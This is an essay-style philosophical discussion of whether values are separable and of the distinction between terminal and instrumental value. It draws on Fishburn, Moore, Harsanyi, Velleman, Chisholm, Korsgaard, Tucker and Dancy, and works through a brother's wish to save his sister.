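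Fishburn proved that, if his condition holds for any number of features, we can write the utility of a combination as a sum with one term for each feature. For two features the proof takes only a few lines. Choose some combination (a0, b0) as the zero of the utility scale, and put a0 and b0 in place of a' and b' in the equation. It then reduces to

U(a, b) = U(a, b0) + U(a0, b)

The first term depends only on a and the second only on b.

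The earthquake passes this test if the brother has the following utilities:

| | Strangers safe | A million strangers killed |
|---|---|---|
| Sister lives | 1 | −999 |
| Sister dies | 0 | −1000 |

A coin flip between the best and the worst of these outcomes has an expected utility of (1 − 1000)/2 = −499.5. A coin flip between the other two has (−999 + 0)/2 = −499.5, so he is indifferent. The earthquake matters far more to him than her survival, but her survival adds 1 whether or not the earthquake happens. A man who thought that her life would be tainted if so many people had died for it might give that outcome −999.8, and he would fail the test.

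The value of a pair of shoes also doesn't divide between the two shoes. Suppose the pair has a utility of 10, and having one shoe or none has a utility of 0. A gamble that yields both shoes on heads and neither on tails has an expected utility of 5, while one that yields the left shoe on heads and the right shoe on tails has an expected utility of 0. In both gambles, the chance of getting each shoe is 50%, yet anyone with these utilities would prefer the first.

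An agent can prefer more of something in all circumstances even if the value of that thing isn't separable, because the amount it adds can vary with the circumstances. Suppose that the utility of the sister's remaining life is the number of years she has left multiplied by their quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty years are better than ten at any quality above 0. But a coin flip between twenty years at quality 1 and ten years at quality 0.5 has an expected utility of (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5, whereas swapping the qualities gives (10 + 10)/2 = 10. In Keeney and Raiffa's terms, her years still satisfy two weaker conditions. They satisfy *preferential independence* because the ranking of different numbers of years doesn't depend on the quality, and *utility independence* because the ranking of gambles over numbers of years doesn't depend on it either.

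### Combinations that cannot occur

The black hole case is harder to test. One feature is whether the sister is alive next year, and the other is whether a black hole swallows the Earth this week. She can't be alive next year if the Earth is swallowed this week, so one of the four combinations is impossible, and nobody can offer the brother a gamble that includes it.

Checking whether the remaining utilities fit a sum doesn't help, because any three utilities would. With utilities of 1 for her survival on an intact Earth, 0 for her death on an intact Earth and −1000 for the black hole, we can assign 1 to her being alive and −1000 to the black hole. Had the utilities been 7, 3 and −50, we could have assigned 4 to her being alive, −53 to the black hole and a constant of 3 to every outcome. With the original figures, the sum implies a utility of −999 for the missing combination, but −5000 would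 be equally consistent with all the brother's preferences.

The original counterexample therefore cannot show whether her survival has a value of its own. To test that, we have to change the story. If she could escape on a rocket, for example, all four combinations would be possible, and we could ask the brother whether her life would be worth as much to him if everyone else died.

Gaps like this one complicate the weaker tests too. *Utility Independence on Subsets of Product Sets* (Fishburn, 1976) examines utility independence for two features when only some of their combinations are possible. It considers three conditions on preferences between gambles, each stronger than the last. The strongest is necessary and sufficient for utility independence when there are finitely many consequences, but Fishburn's examples show that it isn't generally sufficient when there are infinitely many.

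### Moore's organic unities

Shoes are a means to walking, but ends can combine in the same way. G. E. Moore thought that consciousness of a beautiful object had great value in itself, although mere consciousness and the object each had little or none. He called such a whole an *organic unity*, and held that we must not assume the value of a whole to be the sum of the values of its parts, which he assessed by imagining each part existing alone. The philosopher C. D. Broad compared organic unities to two pleasant tunes that make a horrible noise when played together.

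W. D. Ross's example resembles Fishburn's test, but it uses two people in place of the two sides of the coin, so it needs no probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross compares two situations. In one, a good person is happy and a bad person is unhappy. In the other, the good person is unhappy and the bad person is happy. Each situation has one good person and one bad, and one happy person and one unhappy, so if virtue and happiness were separable and we added up their values, the two situations would be equally good. Ross thinks the first is better.

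Moore refined his principle in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He distinguishes a thing's value *as a whole*, which arises solely from the combination of its parts, from its value *on the whole*, which also includes the values of the parts. His example is vindictive punishment, which combines wickedness and pain. Both are evils, but some people think the two together are less bad than either alone. If the wickedness and the pain are each worth −10, and the punishment's value on the whole is −8, then its value as a whole is +12, because the parts sum to −20.

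Moore's value "as a whole" is what decision theorists would call an interaction, the part of a combination's value that doesn't belong to any member on its own. He also noticed that it has practical consequences. If the wickedness already exists, adding the pain improves matters from −10 to −8, and this improvement is desirable for its own sake, apart from any deterrent effect. But Moore saw no reason to think that a whole made up only of two such evils could ever be good on the whole, so the chance to punish wickedness is no reason to welcome it.

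### Whether the parts change

In Moore's view, the pain in this example is still worth −10 after it becomes part of a punishment, and the extra 12 belongs to the combination. One could instead hold that the pain itself becomes good when a wicked person suffers it. Thomas Hurka, in *Value Theory*, calls these the holistic and the variability interpretations of Moore's principle and notes that they can always agree about the overall value of a state of affairs.

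Hurka illustrates this with John Stuart Mill's view of higher pleasures, on which reading poetry adds value to a life only when the reader enjoys it. Suppose the enjoyment by itself is worth 1, joyless reading is worth 0, and reading with enjoyment is worth 10. A holist says the reading is still worth 0, the enjoyment 1 and their combination another 9. On the variability interpretation, the reading is now worth 9 and the enjoyment still 1. The total is 10 in both cases, and Hurka sees no significant reason to prefer either interpretation.

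This complicates the contrast between outweighing and altering. Fishburn's test uses only the utilities of whole combinations, so it can detect an interaction but can't show whether a part has changed in value or the whole has gained some value of its own. A holist can therefore say that every event keeps the same value in all circumstances, even when the test fails. But the holist can no longer work out from that value alone how much the event adds to an outcome, since that also depends on the interaction. Someone deciding what to do faces the same difficulty under either description.

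Hurka thinks that our emotions sometimes support one of the interpretations. If a criminal's deserved pain had become purely good, the right response would be plain pleasure. But the best response seems to be a sombre mixture of satisfaction that justice is being done and distress at the infliction of pain. This suggests that the pain is still bad as pain. Undeserved pleasure is more controversial. Some philosophers hold that a vicious person's pleasure is still good as pleasure but worse as something undeserved, while others hold that it isn't good in any respect.

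The brother's tears are the same kind of evidence, since he would hardly grieve for a life that had become worthless to him. Emotions are weaker evidence than preferences because people also grieve out of habit or confusion, but preferences between whole outcomes can't settle the matter.

Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value stays the same even when its contribution to different wholes varies. Some philosophers go further. Jonathan Dancy, for instance, believes that intrinsic value itself can change from good to bad with the context.

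### Counting each value once

Even someone who rejects organic unities can't calculate the value of a whole by adding up the values of all its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, so the whole should be worth 60. But each pair of goods is also a part of the whole, and the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50. Adding these to the original 60 gives 180, which counts every good three times.

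To avoid this, we have to choose which parts to count. In 1967, Gilbert Harman was among the first to discuss this explicitly and to suggest that some states have *basic* intrinsic value, from which we compute the values of the rest. ("Intrinsic value" here means terminal value.) He didn't say precisely what makes a value basic, and he knew of no way to show that the other values are always sums of basic ones.

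Adding doesn't work for some states. Suppose that John's pleasure is worth 10 and Jane's displeasure is worth −20. The state in which both occur is plausibly worth −10, but adding doesn't give us the value of the state that John is pleased *or* Jane is displeased, or of the state that John is not pleased. Jeffrey's formula assigns a desirability to an "or", but desirability isn't what a state is worth for its own sake.

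In *Basic Intrinsic Value* (2000), Fred Feldman proposed several conditions that a state must meet to have basic value. For instance, its value must be a definite amount that no organic unity can defeat. Feldman claims that we can compute the value of an entire world by adding basic values, but he doesn't claim this for every value. Michael Zimmerman suggested, roughly, that a state has basic value if it has intrinsic value and none of its proper parts does. He concluded that "or" states and negative states have no intrinsic value, so the awkward questions about John and Jane don't arise.

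The remedy stops the double counting, but it can't guarantee that familiar ends will turn out to be basic. "My sister is alive" would fail Feldman's condition if a permanent coma could defeat its value. "My sister is living a conscious life" is a better candidate. If some other circumstance would spoil the value of this too, we can add its absence to the description. After enough such additions, the bearer of basic value may be almost a complete outcome. Whether the process stops early depends on how much the things we care about interact, which a definition of basic value can't settle.

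### Dividing the utility of a set

The economist John Harsanyi introduced a method for this kind of accounting in game theory, where the problem is to divide the earnings of a coalition among its members. It works equally well for goods. Start with the utility of having none of them and set it at 0. Each single good then gets a contribution equal to its utility. Each pair gets whatever is left of its utility after we subtract the contributions of its two members. Each group of three gets whatever is left after we subtract the contributions of its members and its pairs, and so on. The results are called Harsanyi dividends:

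contribution of a set = utility of the set − sum of the contributions of all its smaller subsets

The utility of any set is then the sum of the contributions of all its subsets, including the set itself. With the independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, each pair contributes 0. The first two goods, for instance, are worth 30 together, so their contribution as a pair is 30 − 10 − 20 = 0. All three together also contribute 0, so the total is 60. Combinations are still parts of the whole, but their contributions no longer include what their members have already contributed.

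Each shoe contributes 0, and the pair contributes 10 − 0 − 0 = 10. This seems to show that a single shoe has no value and that all the value is in the combination.

But that result depends on our having started with no shoes. Suppose that you own the pair and consider what you might lose. Losing the left shoe costs 10, and so does losing the right one. Losing both costs only 10 as well, because the first loss has already made the other shoe useless. The two separate losses add up to −20, so we need an interaction of +10 to arrive at the correct total of −10. Starting with the left shoe alone produces yet another division:

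| Starting point | Effect of changing the left shoe | Effect of changing the right shoe | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shoes | gaining it: 0 | gaining it: 0 | +10 |
| Both shoes | losing it: −10 | losing it: −10 | +10 |
| Left shoe only | losing it: 0 | gaining it: +10 | −10 |

All three rows describe the same four utilities. Someone who asks what the left shoe is worth apart from the right one can get the answer 0 or 10, and the utilities give no reason to prefer either answer. Game theorists often divide an interaction equally among the members of a group, which would give each shoe a value of 5. Gaining or losing a shoe never changes the utility by 5, though an equal split may be a fair way to divide the earnings of two business partners.

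Moore's way of valuing the parts of an organic unity is arbitrary in the same way. A beautiful object adds almost no value to an otherwise empty world, but removing it from a world in which someone is admiring it destroys nearly all the value there. Moore started from the empty world because he wanted to know what each thing was worth by itself. People deciding what to protect usually start with things that already exist and affect each other.

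Separability itself doesn't depend on the starting point. In every row of the table, the interaction is either plus or minus the same quantity:

U(both) − U(left only) − U(right only) + U(neither)

If this quantity is 0 from one starting point, it is 0 from all of them. The brother in the earthquake table gains 1 if his sister lives and loses 1 if she dies, whether or not the strangers are safe. So an agent whose values are separable can say how much each contributes without first choosing a baseline, but when values interact, each one's contribution depends on the baseline.

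### Values that are separable in groups

Most people's values are presumably only partly separable. Decision theorists describe this kind of structure with *generalized additive independence*, which requires the utility of an outcome to be a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of features. The groups may overlap.

Suppose the value of the sister's next year depends on whether she is healthy, whether she travels and whether a friend is with her. Good health is worth 4 and the friend's company is worth 2. Travelling is worth nothing by itself, but it adds 3 if she is healthy and 5 if the friend comes along. Health and company don't affect each other's value. Her utility is then the sum of two terms, one for health and travel and the other for travel and company.

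We can test this with gambles too. If she travels, a year with both health and company is worth 4 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 14, a year with neither is worth 0, and a year with only one of them is worth 7. A coin flip between both and neither has an expected utility of 7, the same as a coin flip between health without company and company without health, so health and company pass Fishburn's test once we hold travel fixed. Health and travel fail it. If she is alone, a coin flip between travelling in good health (7) and staying at home ill (0) has an expected utility of 3.5, but a coin flip between staying at home in good health (4) and travelling while ill (0) has an expected utility of 2. The general condition is that an agent must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to every combination *within* each group, however the gambles link one group to another.

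This makes the complete outcomes of the previous section much easier to manage. Suppose the thirty matters that produced more than a billion outcomes interact only in overlapping groups of three (matters 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and so on). The person then needs only 224 numbers, one for each of the 8 combinations in each of the 28 groups.

It also offers a compromise about what can have terminal value. Perhaps the sister's survival, consciousness and freedom from pain together have a fixed value, whatever happens on other continents, even though her survival alone doesn't. However, if the groups overlap, we can add 1 to the health-and-travel term and subtract 1 from the travel-and-company term whenever she travels, without changing any total. So even the value of a group is partly a matter of convention. And any utility function satisfies the condition if we put all the features into one group, so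 the condition is informative only when the groups are small.

### Whether a good thing stands whatever happens later

We would most expect values to be separable across time, because later events can't change what has already happened. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of mathematics and AI safety, relies on this to distinguish terminal from instrumental value. Like the LessWrong wiki page, it describes a web of events in which an event's instrumental value depends on its future. Terminal value is usually local, so we can evaluate it at a single event. If a good thing is spread over several events, we evaluate the history up to some point and obtain "a chunk of definite goodness" that later events can't change. For example, when someone enjoys eating chocolate, their preference for it doesn't come from any further effects.

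Arbital is right that a later harm can outweigh an earlier good without erasing it. If the sister has a happy week and a black hole arrives on the eighth day, the week was still happy. But the claim that the goodness stands whatever happens later also implies that later events can't change how good the week was, which is much less obvious. In *Organic Unities*, Chris Heathwood (2013) asks how the value of a person's days relates to the value of her whole life. The simplest answer is that a life is worth the sum of its days, but by Moore's principle we should not assume that a whole is worth the sum of its parts.

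David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the value of a life is not just the sum of the values of its moments. He imagines two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and rises through struggles to success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and declines into a miserable old age. We can match each moment in one life with an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are equal. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the improving life better.

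A defender of adding might reply that these people secretly assume that joys and miseries are more intense in maturity. Velleman doubts it because, if asked, they would say instead that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. He also finds it strange that adding would make a happy childhood a store of well-being that later disasters could reduce but never cancel. When we read the first chapters of a biography, we don't think that the subject has already secured fifteen years' worth of a good life.

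He thinks the value of a success depends on how it relates to other events in a life, not simply on how late it comes. A politician who knew nothing else about his life would probably be indifferent between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties. The politician would care more if he learned that the late success would reward a long struggle and the early success would come before a collapse. Winning office after years of toil shows that the toil was worthwhile, while winning the lottery after the same years makes the toil superfluous, even if both leave him equally well off from day to day.

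Fishburn's test can make this more precise. Suppose the politician's early years bring toil or ease, and his later years bring either high office or a lottery win, which would make him equally well off at each moment. One gamble yields toil followed by office or ease followed by the lottery. The other yields toil followed by the lottery or ease followed by office. If his earlier and later years were separable, he would be indifferent between the gambles. Someone who shares Velleman's view will presumably prefer the first, because it avoids the life in which all the effort turns out to be pointless.

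Velleman gives the example of learning from a tragedy. If the value of a life were the sum of the values of its parts, a person told to learn from a tragedy he had suffered could answer that he would rather read a book, since an equally valuable lesson from the book would make up for the loss equally well. Learning from the tragedy would give it instrumental value, but that doesn't answer him because, as with the prisoner's hacksaw, the value of a means doesn't add to the value of its end. Velleman's answer is that learning from the tragedy changes its place in the person's life. It redeems the tragedy, whereas reading the book would only offset it. This is close to Chisholm's distinction between defeating an evil and balancing it off.

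The same thing can happen to a marriage. In one life, ten bad years end in divorce and a happy second marriage. In another, the ten bad years lead to happiness with the same person. The bad years are equally bad in both lives, but they may contribute to the later happiness only in the second life. A person could reasonably wish the first marriage had worked out without believing its later years would have been happier than those of the second marriage.

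### What later events can change

Velleman thinks later events can change what a period contributes to the value of someone's life, but not how well off he was at the time. If a person raised in hardship sees his hopes come true at forty, his childhood was no better for it. Velleman also thinks that what is good for someone at a moment is really good for him, even when we consider his whole life, because a person lives through each moment as well as through a life. So he agrees with Arbital that there is goodness later events can't change, but he disagrees that we can find the value of a life by adding up that goodness.

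Velleman's explanation is that we assess momentary well-being in a restricted context. When we say that two people are equally well off financially, we ignore their health, although health affects how much good their money does them. So we can't work out someone's overall well-being by adding up their financial, physical and emotional well-being. Velleman compares this to judging how unusual a person is. Red hair is rare and so is a hot temper, but if the two tend to go together, a hot-tempered redhead isn't doubly unusual. Similarly, when we judge how well off someone is at one moment, we ignore how that moment relates to others.

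Both halves of Velleman's position have opponents. Hersch and Weltman (2022) defend *well-being atomism*, the view that the value of a life for the person who lives it depends solely on the value of each of its moments. They have to explain away the preference for the life that improves. *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* argues that fulfilling a past desire now makes the person better off at the time they had it. It starts with desires that take time to satisfy and benefit us throughout that time, then extends the interval. If this is right, momentary well-being isn't local either, and even how good a single day is may depend on later events. Velleman finds such effects hard to believe, since they would imply that a man who dies with many unfulfilled ambitions fared worse and worse as he acquired them.

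Arbital's provision for goods that are spread over time allows a different reply. We could fix the value of the politician's years of toil when they end and credit his election with everything it adds, including what it does for those years, so that we never have to revise an earlier value. Suppose the toil is worth −4 by itself, toil followed by office is worth 10, and toil followed by a lottery win is worth 6. The election is then worth 14 and the lottery win 10. If the politician is elected but later falls into disgrace, and his life is then worth only 3, the disgrace is worth −7.

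This method works for any utilities over a finite series of events, so Velleman's examples can't refute it. But it works for the same reason that the values of successive egg rolls add up in one of his examples. A second egg roll is worth less than the first. If we define its value as whatever it adds to the first, the two values add up to the total by definition, so the sum teaches us nothing about egg rolls. Similarly, the 14 for the election isn't the value of holding office, because the election would have received a different amount after a life of ease. The −4 for the toil is its value only on the assumption that nothing redeems it, so it depends on a starting point, as the values of the shoes did.

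We could drop this assumption if we waited longer before evaluating the history, but the wait may be very long. Velleman recalls that Solon refused to call King Croesus happy until he knew how Croesus's life would end. If Solon was right, we can't settle what a person's youth contributed to his life until he dies. By then we would be evaluating his entire life, including most of the consequences that a local terminal value was supposed to let us ignore. We can usually evaluate the enjoyment of a piece of chocolate much sooner, because hardly anything that happens later changes its place in someone's life.

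## Imagining a thing alone, and conditions that are not reasons

Moore's method for judging what something is worth is to imagine that nothing else exists. We then don't have to wait, perhaps for a lifetime, until later events can no longer change its worth. In *The Ideal*, he tells readers to consider which things would be good "if they existed by themselves, in absolute isolation". To find out which of two things has more value, we compare the values they would have alone.

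Moore intended this test to show which things are good only as means. Car keys and penicillin, for example, would be useless in an otherwise empty universe. He thought that people often mistake what they can't do without for something good in itself. Freedom, he thought, had no value of its own, even if nothing very good can exist in this world without it. Moore also used isolation against hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought they would have to prefer a world of pure pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure that also contained knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty, which he found absurd.

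Moore's test seems to help the brother. On the first definition, his sister's survival has to be desirable in all circumstances, including those with a black hole. In Moore's test, only one circumstance matters, and it contains nothing that could make her survival undesirable. If her life would be good there, it is good in itself, however bad the consequences of saving her may be in the actual world.

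A woman in an otherwise empty universe would have no air, and even if she somehow survived, she would have nobody to talk to and would be nobody's sister. Her brother in the real world might well think such a life worthless, but it wouldn't follow that he wants her to live in the real world only for the sake of something else.

The goods Moore ranks far above all others, personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty, raise the same difficulty. Friendship, for example, needs at least two people. Moore could reply that we should isolate the whole friendship, with both friends in it, but friendships also depend on a shared past, a language and somewhere to meet. The friendship can't exist without these, so isolating it would mean including a good part of the world.

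Isolation can also add value. Monroe Beardsley, whom *A Distinction in Value* quotes, observed that the Post Office could take away a rare stamp's value by printing a few hundred million more copies, without altering the stamp. In an otherwise empty universe, even the most common stamp would be the only one of its kind, so someone who values rare things for their own sake would have to say that it had become precious.

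### Chisholm's repairs

In 1978, Roderick Chisholm proposed a version of the test that doesn't require an empty universe. Roughly, a state of affairs, such as someone's being happy, is good in itself if its goodness could be all the goodness there is in the world. Other things may exist as long as they have no value of their own, so the sister can have air, food and a house. The penicillin fails this test because in any world where it does good, it does so by curing someone, and the cure is good too.

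Chisholm's proposal also differs from the first definition in logical form. It requires her survival to be desirable in at least one suitable world, rather than in every possible world. Other worlds in which a black hole follows her recovery are therefore no objection to it.

Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee showed in 1981 that the details of the proposal don't work, although the general idea is still promising according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, if Jones is happy, then someone is happy, and both states seem good. No world contains only the first, so we need a way to avoid counting them as separate goods. Friendship causes more trouble, because friends usually enjoy each other's company and wish each other well. If enjoyment and goodwill are good in themselves, the friendship may never account for all the goodness in its world. We could treat them as parts of the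 friendship, but then we would have to know which goods belong to it before applying the test.

Chisholm responded in 1981 with a new version in which we ask what attitude would be fitting towards a state if we contemplated it as such, without reference to its circumstances or consequences. We can think about two friends without asking where they live, so this version doesn't require anything to exist alone. The brother can contemplate his sister's being alive and welcome it. If he contemplates the presence of penicillin in someone's blood without considering what it does there, he has no reason to feel anything.

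Brentano, Broad and Ross had already explained goodness through fitting attitudes, and their approach has well-known problems. Krister Bykvist describes a state in which there are happy egrets and nobody who welcomes anything. If the happiness of egrets is good, this state seems good too. But if people can welcome only what is actually the case, nobody can welcome this state, because then somebody would be welcoming something. In another counterexample, an evil demon will make you suffer severely unless you value him for his own sake. You have an excellent reason to value him, yet he isn't good. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem, and they still disagree about how serious it is. Neither problem affects the sister's case much, since people can welcome her recovery and their reason to value it doesn't come from a threat.

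The brother faces a more relevant difficulty in knowing what to leave out. "My sister is alive" could be true whether or not she is conscious. If he contemplates her survival with pleasure, he has probably imagined her awake and at home. He could include consciousness in the state he contemplates, or treat it as one of the circumstances and ignore it. He can't tell from Chisholm's instruction which to do.

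### Valuing a thing for its relations

Moore assumed that whatever is good for its own sake is good because of its internal properties. Dussault (2014) calls this Moore's intrinsicality principle in *Fitting-Attitude Analyses and the Relation Between Final and Intrinsic Value*. The principle explains why Moore trusted the test of imagining a thing alone. A thing that loses its relations to everything else still has its internal properties, so it should keep whatever value it has for its own sake.

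Korsgaard rejects this principle. She thinks philosophers who contrast "intrinsic" with "instrumental" goodness have merged two distinctions that her paper keeps apart. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, explains that the distinction between ends and means concerns how we value things, while the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether things have value in themselves or get it from another source. So we could value something as an end even if its value comes from another source.

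Korsgaard says that people value luxurious instruments, such as mink coats and beautifully enamelled frying pans, for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness". People who want a mink coat wouldn't swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, and they may list it among their lifelong wishes, beside travel and peace of mind. But if human beings didn't feel the cold, nobody would ever have thought about coats. Similarly, the owner of an enamelled pan doesn't treat it merely as a way to fry eggs, although he might lose interest in it if it had a hole in the bottom.

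Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The signing is long over, but Kagan suggests that the pen's continued existence has value as an end, and that destroying it would make the world worse. An identical pen that Lincoln never touched would have no such value. The pen's value therefore depends on its history, which is left out when we imagine the pen alone, as Moore's test requires.

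As Langton explains Immanuel Kant's view, people always value happiness for its own sake, but it is good only on the condition that a good will accompanies it. This might be because happiness helps people to do their duty, because good people deserve it, or because their choosing it makes it good. Korsgaard's interpretation emphasises choice, while Langton thinks Kant cared most about desert. If Langton is right, a man's happiness is good only if he is virtuous, but he doesn't want to be happy as a means to virtue.

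*A Distinction in Value* objects to Korsgaard's original argument, which relied on the idea that our interest in things gives them their value. The conventions of chess make certain moves legal, and they lie outside the board, but a player explaining why a particular move is legal will point to the position on the board. Similarly, even if our desires confer value on a sunset, it may be valuable only because of internal properties such as its colours. The pen is a better example of value that depends on more than internal properties, because people value it *for* its connection with Lincoln. Other examples are a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and a wilderness that people value because no human being has touched it.

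In her Kantian theory, Korsgaard argued that humanity, meaning our capacity for rational choice, is the condition of all value and must therefore be valuable itself. She reports that some readers couldn't see why this followed, and their doubt is reasonable, since something may be necessary for value without having any. She later gave up the claim that whatever confers value must be valuable. In *Natural History of the Good Selections*, Korsgaard (2025) argues that everything good must be good for someone. If so, a beautiful object would have no value in a universe with no one it could be good for, so Moore's test would be no use for pens and paintings.

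### The pen, or a fact about the pen

W. D. Ross would have denied that the frying pan is good for its own sake. On his view, any such value belongs to the *fact* that the pan plays a certain role in our lives. The role is part of that fact, so the fact's value doesn't depend on anything outside it. Michael Zimmerman likewise argues that only states have value for their own sake. Moore's principle survives on this view because the value belongs to the whole fact or state, not to the pan alone.

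Tucker defends Moore in the same way. He argues that an end is something we can aim to bring about, and nobody can bring about a pen or a person. Your goal can be to listen to Lucy or learn from her, but it can't be Lucy. So the brother's end would be that his sister lives, not the sister herself. Tucker also considers a friendship that is good only if it makes the two friends happy. Then their *happy* friendship is good without any further condition. We can't give value to both the friendship and the happy friendship, because we would be counting the same good twice. Tucker chooses the happy friendship because it includes everything that explains its value.

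Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree that things and persons are never ends in this sense, and conclude that "value as an end" is a misleading name for the value something has for its own sake. Their main reply to Tucker's side, in *A Distinction in Value*, is that the dress gives value to the states that involve it, rather than getting its value from them. They suspect that philosophers prefer to assign value to states out of a belief that the only way to respond to value is to prefer or promote something. We can promote states, but we can also respond to value by respecting a person or taking care of a dress.

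This reply is convincing in the sister's case. Because her brother loves her, he wants it to be true that she lives, and his love isn't a response to the value of that state. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) adds a useful distinction between things of ultimate concern, on whose behalf we act, and things that contribute value to something larger. This distinction is separate from whether we value a thing as a means. The brother acts on his sister's behalf, but it would be strange to preserve a pen for the pen's benefit.

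In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker also gives a more specific argument against the examples. He starts with Kagan's claim that the pen is valuable because it was once so useful. But its usefulness was valuable only because of what it brought about. If we join the two explanations, the pen is valuable because something else is, so its value isn't ultimate. Diana's dress has the same problem, because it would have a different value if she had been a villain. Tucker concludes that such things have *sentimental* value, which exists because of our feelings and is neither instrumental nor final. He admits that his argument doesn't clearly apply to the wilderness, which Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think we would still value even if we could never visit it.

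Langton's example of a wedding ring supports part of Tucker's diagnosis. Rudolph values his ring for the sake of his marriage, not for its own sake. But he doesn't value it merely for its effects either, though it may have some, such as making him uneasy when he notices it while flirting. So we can value a thing for the sake of something else without treating it as a means. The pen could be another case, because it has nothing left to produce, whereas the penicillin's value comes from a cure it will produce. Tucker's joined explanation shows that the pen's value depends on the value of emancipation, but not that the pen is valuable in the way a tool is.

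The brother doesn't need to settle what kind of value pens have. If he follows Tucker's method, he can describe his end as "my sister lives, and no black hole swallows the Earth", which makes the absence of a black hole part of the end instead of a separate condition. But this seems to misdescribe what he wants for her. A happy friendship is a recognisable thing to aim for, and its happiness is part of what makes it good. The absence of a black hole doesn't make her life good in the same way.

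### What favours an action and what enables it

Jonathan Dancy's distinction between favouring and enabling explains why. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he considers someone who has promised to do something. The promise favours doing it, meaning that it is a reason to do it. Nobody forced the person to promise, and he is able to do what he promised. These facts aren't further reasons to do it. But if someone had forced him to promise, the promise would give him no reason, so the absence of force *enables* the promise to count in favour. He also has no stronger reason to do something else. This fact is different, because the promise would still favour the action without it, though it might no longer be true that he ought to perform it.

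The brother has a reason to give the injection because it will save his sister. In the black hole case, she would die anyway and the injection would do her no good unless the Earth survived, so the Earth's survival enables his reason to exist. In the earthquake case, her survival would still be a reason to give the injection, but the deaths of a million strangers would be a stronger reason against it. Saving her is worthwhile in both cases only if no disaster follows, but he does not save her *in order to* avoid a disaster.

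This is the most direct answer to the black hole case. Yudkowsky's first definition counts something as a means if its value depends on its consequences. But a means is valuable because of what it brings about, and saving his sister doesn't bring about the Earth's survival, since the Earth would have survived even if she had died. If anything, the Earth's survival is a means to hers, because she needs somewhere to live.

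Ben Bradley's *Is Intrinsic Value Conditional?* (2002) makes the difference more exact with an account of indirect contribution. As Tucker reports it, something with merely instrumental value contributes to the value of the world by bringing something else of value into it. The penicillin contributes indirectly because it brings about the cure, while her survival contributes directly, since no further good has to follow from it. Bradley sides with Moore and argues that Moore's followers can explain the supposed cases of conditional value. But someone who rejects his conclusion can still use the account to distinguish a means from an end that has conditions.

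Dancy goes much further than distinguishing enablers from reasons. He is a *holist* about reasons, which means he thinks a fact that favours something in one case may be no reason for it, or even a reason against it, in another. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

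Dancy holds a similar view about value. *A Distinction in Value* quotes him as distinguishing the features that make a thing valuable from features that affect whether the first kind can do so. A thing may be valuable only because of its internal features, while the enabling features belong to something else. Its value can then change even if nothing inside it does. If Dancy is right, isolation is an unreliable test even for things that are good because of their internal features, because it could remove something that enables those features to make the thing good, or something that prevents them from doing so.

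Dancy's opponents can answer by enlarging the reason. Perhaps your reason for believing the object is red is that it looks red *and* you haven't taken the drug, in which case the complete reason always counts in the same direction. This is Tucker's method again. Dancy, however, thinks the facts on which a value depends may be too open-ended to state in general terms. If the brother's reason has to mention every circumstance that could spoil it, he would need to rule out permanent comas, black holes and countless other disasters he has never thought of. He could not then state his complete reason, although he knows perfectly well why he is giving the injection.

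### Conditions that change the amount

A condition either enables a reason or doesn't, but circumstances can also make a reason stronger or weaker. Ralf Bader's *Conditions, Modifiers, and Holism* (2016) therefore separates the source of a reason from its conditions, which determine whether it holds, and from *modifiers*, which affect its strength. For the man who thought the strangers' deaths would taint the sister's life, her survival adds 1 if they are safe but only 0.2 if they die. The earthquake therefore weakens his reason to save her and also gives him a separate reason not to. A brother who thinks her life would be worth 1 in either case accepts only the second of these effects.

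It helps to apply the same care to desires. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argue in *Desires* (2008) that every desire has both an object and a condition. Suppose a man wants a drink this evening on condition that he is still thirsty. The drink is the object of his desire, and his thirst is its condition:

| | Still thirsty | No longer thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Has a drink | Desire satisfied | Desire cancelled |
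| Has no drink | Desire frustrated | Desire cancelled |

A man who wants a drink if he is thirsty hasn't been denied anything if he isn't thirsty. Another man might want the combination of being thirsty and having a drink. He looks forward to quenching his thirst, and would be disappointed if either were missing. He might even eat salted nuts beforehand to make himself thirsty. The first man has no reason to do that, because he doesn't want to be thirsty.

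The brother seems to want his sister to live whether or not there is a black hole, and the black hole only stops him from acting on that desire. If he wanted her to live only on condition that saving her wouldn't destroy the Earth, his desire would be conditional in the same way, and learning about the black hole would cancel it. But Yudkowsky says that he would cry, and people don't cry over cancelled desires. So the condition applies to his decision to save her, not to his love for her. A different brother, who wanted her to live only if she would be conscious, might feel that a permanent coma had cancelled his desire to keep her body alive.

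### Where to draw the line

Some of these differences show up in preferences. In the earthquake table, the sister's survival adds 1 whether or not the strangers are safe, so their safety can't be a condition of its value. We can establish this by offering the brother the gambles in Fishburn's test, without first deciding which of his values are terminal. So when values are separable, preferences between outcomes can show that a disaster affects only the final decision.

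Imagining a thing alone is less informative when values interact. Moore asks what the emotion that suits Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would be worth to someone unaware of the notes and the relations between them. He also thinks hearing the music without any feeling isn't enough. Suppose hearing and emotion are worth 10 together and nothing apart. We could say that the emotion is worth 10 on condition that the listener hears the music, that the hearing is worth 10 on condition that he feels the emotion, or that only the combination has value. All three descriptions give every outcome the same utility, so we can't tell from preferences between outcomes which is the reason and which is the condition.

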